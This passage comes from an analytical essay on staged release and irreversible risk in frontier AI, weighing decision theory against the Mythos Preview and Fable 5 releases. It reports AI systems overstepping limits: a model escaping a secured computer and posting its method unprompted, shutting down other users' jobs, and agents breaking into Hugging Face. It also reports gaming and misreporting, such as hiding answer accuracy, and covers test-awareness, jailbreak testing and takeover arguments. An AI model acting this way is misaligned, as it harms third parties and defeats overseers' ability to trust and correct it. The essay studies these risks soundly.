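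The remedy is a stopping rule that also limits what the pilot may try and how long it may run. Adner and Levinthal acknowledged that a company following such a rule may miss an opportunity it did not expect. If Honda had decided in 1959 to leave America unless its larger motorcycles succeeded, it might have left before anyone asked about the Super Cub.

Anthropic set part of such a rule in April, when it said it would need safeguards that reliably blocked the most dangerous outputs before a general release. It did not say what test results would count as reliable. When it launched Fable 5, it reported that more than 1,000 hours of attempts in a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. An outside tester tried 30 publicly known techniques without getting the model to comply with any harmful request. But the UK's AI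 Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing.

These are fairly strong results, and Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, so it may have finished the safeguards in the week after June 2. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened or whether Anthropic decided to release the model and then judged the results good enough. They could have told if Anthropic had announced in April that it would wait for, say, a full assessment by the institute in which testers found no universal jailbreak.

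### When the loss is permanent

Dixit and Pindyck's investor can lose only the price of a factory. Twenty years earlier, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) had studied projects that destroy something nobody can replace. For example, suppose logging a forest would earn 12 today. The standing forest is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing, and people will know which in a year. Its average value is 10, so someone who compares averages will log it now. Someone who waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 20 and log it for 12 if it doesn't, which averages 16 before any cost of the delay. The French economist Claude Henry independently showed, also in 1974, that decision-makers who replace uncertain outcomes with averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

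In the forest example, people learn the answer whether or not anyone cuts a tree, but an AI developer may have to build a more capable model to learn how it behaves. In that case, irreversibility is a reason to keep the step small and contained, but waiting will supply the missing knowledge only if researchers can get it from existing models.

A small step also has to reveal the problem. In the earlier example, where the pilot costs 10, suppose that scaling up an unsound product now does 10,000 of irreparable damage, and that the pilot fails to reveal an unsound product with probability *m*. When the pilot misses the problem, the company loses the 100 it spent on scaling up as well as the 10,000. The product is unsound half the time, so the chance of this 10,100 loss is *m*/2, and staging is worth 40 − 5,050*m*. Without the permanent damage, it would be worth 40 − 50*m*.

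| Chance that the pilot misses an unsound product | Value of staging if failure costs only money | Value of staging if failure also costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5% | 39.75 | 14.75 |
| 0.8% | 39.6 | −0.4 |
| 5% | 37.5 | −212.5 |
| 50% | 15 | −2,485 |

A company that risks only its money can profit from a pilot that misses almost 80% of unsound products. If failure is permanent, the miss rate *m* has to stay below about 0.8%, or the company would do better not to start.

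The same limit applies to the company's response. If executives scale up after the pilot reveals the problem, the damage is the same as if the pilot had missed it. Even perfect tests are not enough if executives override one bad result in a hundred. OpenAI's staff had seen their agents exchanging forbidden messages weeks before those agents broke into Hugging Face, so *m* realistically includes warnings that nobody acts on.

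False alarms do much less damage. If the pilot wrongly condemns a sound product 20% of the time, the company loses 10 on average. It would accept that loss to cut *m* from 0.7% to 0.3%, which is worth about 20. Anthropic followed the same logic when it deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests.

Showing that *m* is below 0.8% is very hard. A testing method would have to catch about 380 dangerous models in a row before its developer could be 95% confident of that figure. Nobody has 380 dangerous models to practise on, and a record built on weak models might not apply to strong ones.

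Risk accumulates over repeated steps, as in the earlier example of fifty steps. A 1% chance of ruin at each of twenty steps comes to about 18%, and keeping the total below 1% would mean a risk of about 0.05% at each. Even if a company stayed at the 0.8% limit, where each step just breaks even, it would have about a 15% chance of causing the permanent loss within twenty steps. The break-even calculation also treats each step separately, although a company that ruins itself loses the gains from every later step too.

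The loss of 10,000 is an invented figure. If the loss were 1,000,000, the limit on *m* would fall to 0.008%, so the answer depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can measure. The calculation therefore cannot settle whether a developer should release a particular model. It does show that people who disagree about the release need to argue about whether a permanent loss is possible at all and how often small trials would fail to reveal it in advance.

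### What the 24-hour review missed

Anthropic's internal review of Mythos Preview is a small piece of evidence about *m*. A team ran about a dozen kinds of test in 24 hours, including replaying a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers and trying to persuade the model to steal its own weights. The team found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended letting staff use the model.

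Staff then recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a researcher had a simulated user tell the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Another version was told to end one evaluation job and shut down similar jobs belonging to every user. In a third case, the model came across an answer by a forbidden route and reasoned that its own answer should not look too accurate.

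Anthropic wrote that the review caught none of the most concerning behaviour, and that the company did not know how risky these early versions were when it first gave them to staff. The review included too few of the long tasks in which the problems arose. The worst behaviour was also rare, and the small group of testers used the model in fewer ways than the whole staff later did. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models with more realistic tests.

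Staging still worked in a broader sense. Monitoring of internal use caught what the review had missed, Anthropic changed the training, and it had seen no equally severe misbehaviour from the version it released in April. This was possible because the mistakes were survivable. If the first serious error during internal use had been permanent, a later stage could not have made up for a weak review. One review of one model cannot reliably estimate *m*, but this one gives no reason to think that *m* is below 1%.

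### Whether there is a second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI development will eventually reach a step where a mistake cannot be undone. Developers cannot specify the goals a model will develop in training. An AI far more capable than people, and pursuing goals they did not intend, would have reason to stop them from interfering and would be able to. Researchers can test their safety methods repeatedly on AIs too weak to take over, but the methods have to work the first time on an AI that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot reach to repair after launch. They call for an international halt.

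Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers learn from small failures, but they argue that lessons from AIs that cannot defeat their overseers must still hold for AIs that can, and that nobody can check beforehand whether they do. Someone could reply that there may be no single gap between the two, because AIs will gain power gradually and an early, clumsy attempt to seize control would alert everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a sufficiently capable AI would wait until it expected to succeed. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an AI could become able to conceal its aims before it became able to win.

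Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI's capability from the power people give it. Organisations take years to change how they work, especially where errors are dangerous, so harms should appear gradually and in minor uses first. An AI that took its instructions far too literally would fail at ordinary office tasks long before anyone put it in charge of something important. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, over attempts to prevent one predicted disaster. They also distrust policies based on estimates of existential risk, and would presumably distrust the invented loss of 10,000 too.

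Project Glasswing is a good example of resilience. Once programmers fix a flaw, attackers cannot use it, whichever AI model they have. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. But building resilience takes time, as the overloaded open-source maintainers found.

Their argument about slow adoption is weakest inside the AI companies. Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview after a single day of review, then gave the model more freedom and less supervision than earlier ones because it was so reliable. Caution among customers also does not protect outsiders during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems even though Hugging Face had not adopted them.

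David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, offered a third approach in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He described a dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help. He wanted people to choose technologies whose errors can be found quickly and corrected cheaply. He later argued that large plants with long lead times are hard to correct, which fits what happened at Shoreham.

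By this standard, a developer should keep its models' weights private, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so that it can withdraw the models. But withdrawing a model can become disruptive within days. Although Anthropic complied with the government's directive, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be cause to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic was probably right that this flaw was minor. But a developer could make the same argument about a serious flaw, and could cite more users each month.

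### What each argument has to assume

Each of these arguments depends on whether small failures resemble large ones, whether models behave the same way once they are powerful as they did in tests, and whether rivals leave a developer time to stop.

| Argument | Small failures resemble large ones | Models behave alike when tested and when powerful | Rivals allow time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares: no second try | Has to fail at the decisive step, unless the assumption about testing fails there | Has to fail at the decisive step, unless small failures are misleading | The danger doesn't depend on it; their remedy is for governments to create the time |
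| Narayanan and Kapoor: gradual harm and resilience | Has to hold, so that minor accidents give warning | Has to hold mostly, or other controls must work when it does not | Matters less for stopping, but defenders need time to adapt |
| Collingridge: keep technology correctable | Has to hold well enough for errors to show while correction is cheap | Has to hold, because people can correct only what they can see | Has to hold, or less correctable designs will win |

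All three assumptions held fairly well in an earlier case. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the resulting bacteria might spread disease. The next year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed to resume under strict containment. American rules in 1976 banned the riskiest experiments and required weakened bacteria for others. Researchers then tested a bad case by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Officials relaxed the rules over the following years.

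In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse drew on this history to argue that people can learn by trial and error even about very dangerous technologies, if they begin with strict precautions and loosen them as evidence comes in. This assumed that researchers could learn a good deal about a wider release from a test in mice, that bacteria would not act differently when watched, and that the laboratories were few and close enough to one another for a voluntary pause to last. Anthropic similarly began its release of Mythos with strict precautions and then loosened them, but the three assumptions are less secure for AI.

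The evidence on whether small failures give warning of large ones is mixed. During training, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview gaming its tasks in ways that loosely resembled its later misbehaviour, though it could not tell how far this would carry over to real use. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, models at both Anthropic and OpenAI had got round restrictions to finish a task, and the agents in the break-in did the same thing with worse results. These warnings favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

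However, the number of incidents can fall while the danger grows. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far but also the one that probably posed the greatest risk of harm from misbehaviour. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up much harder climbs. If incidents fall from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000 while the damage from each rises fiftyfold, a developer that counts only incidents would report an improvement even though total harm is five times as high.

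The assumption about testing is more doubtful. By examining the model's internal workings, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview had privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. A model can notice a test without behaving differently because of it, and Anthropic found no evidence of a coherent hidden goal. Its 24-hour review also included a version of the model in which researchers had suppressed this awareness. But there is very little room for error when failure is permanent. If one dangerous model in a hundred recognised its tests and behaved well until they ended, *m* would exceed 0.8% however good the tests were otherwise. Anthropic warned that its current methods could easily prove inadequate for much more advanced systems.

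A weak model can also behave well because it has no opportunity to do serious harm. Its record is then little evidence of how a stronger model will behave. This is enough for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that the lessons of testing fail at the decisive step, even if neither model is deliberately deceptive.

Holding Mythos back gave defenders a head start of several months at best. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found the model a step up from earlier leading models, at a time when cyber capabilities were already improving rapidly. By mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding flaws and writing attacks. Epoch AI thinks some comparisons between the two companies' models were misleading,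 because they used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

Competition also changes how much risk a developer will accept. Suppose a developer believes that if it holds back, a rival will cause the same permanent loss nine times out of ten. Its own decision then adds only a tenth of the 10,000, and the highest value of *m* it can tolerate rises from 0.8% to about 7%. This reasoning is sound for a single developer that is right about its rivals. But if every leading developer reasons this way, each may go ahead with tests it would have rejected if it had no rivals, which helps make their belief that someone else would cause the disaster anyway come true.
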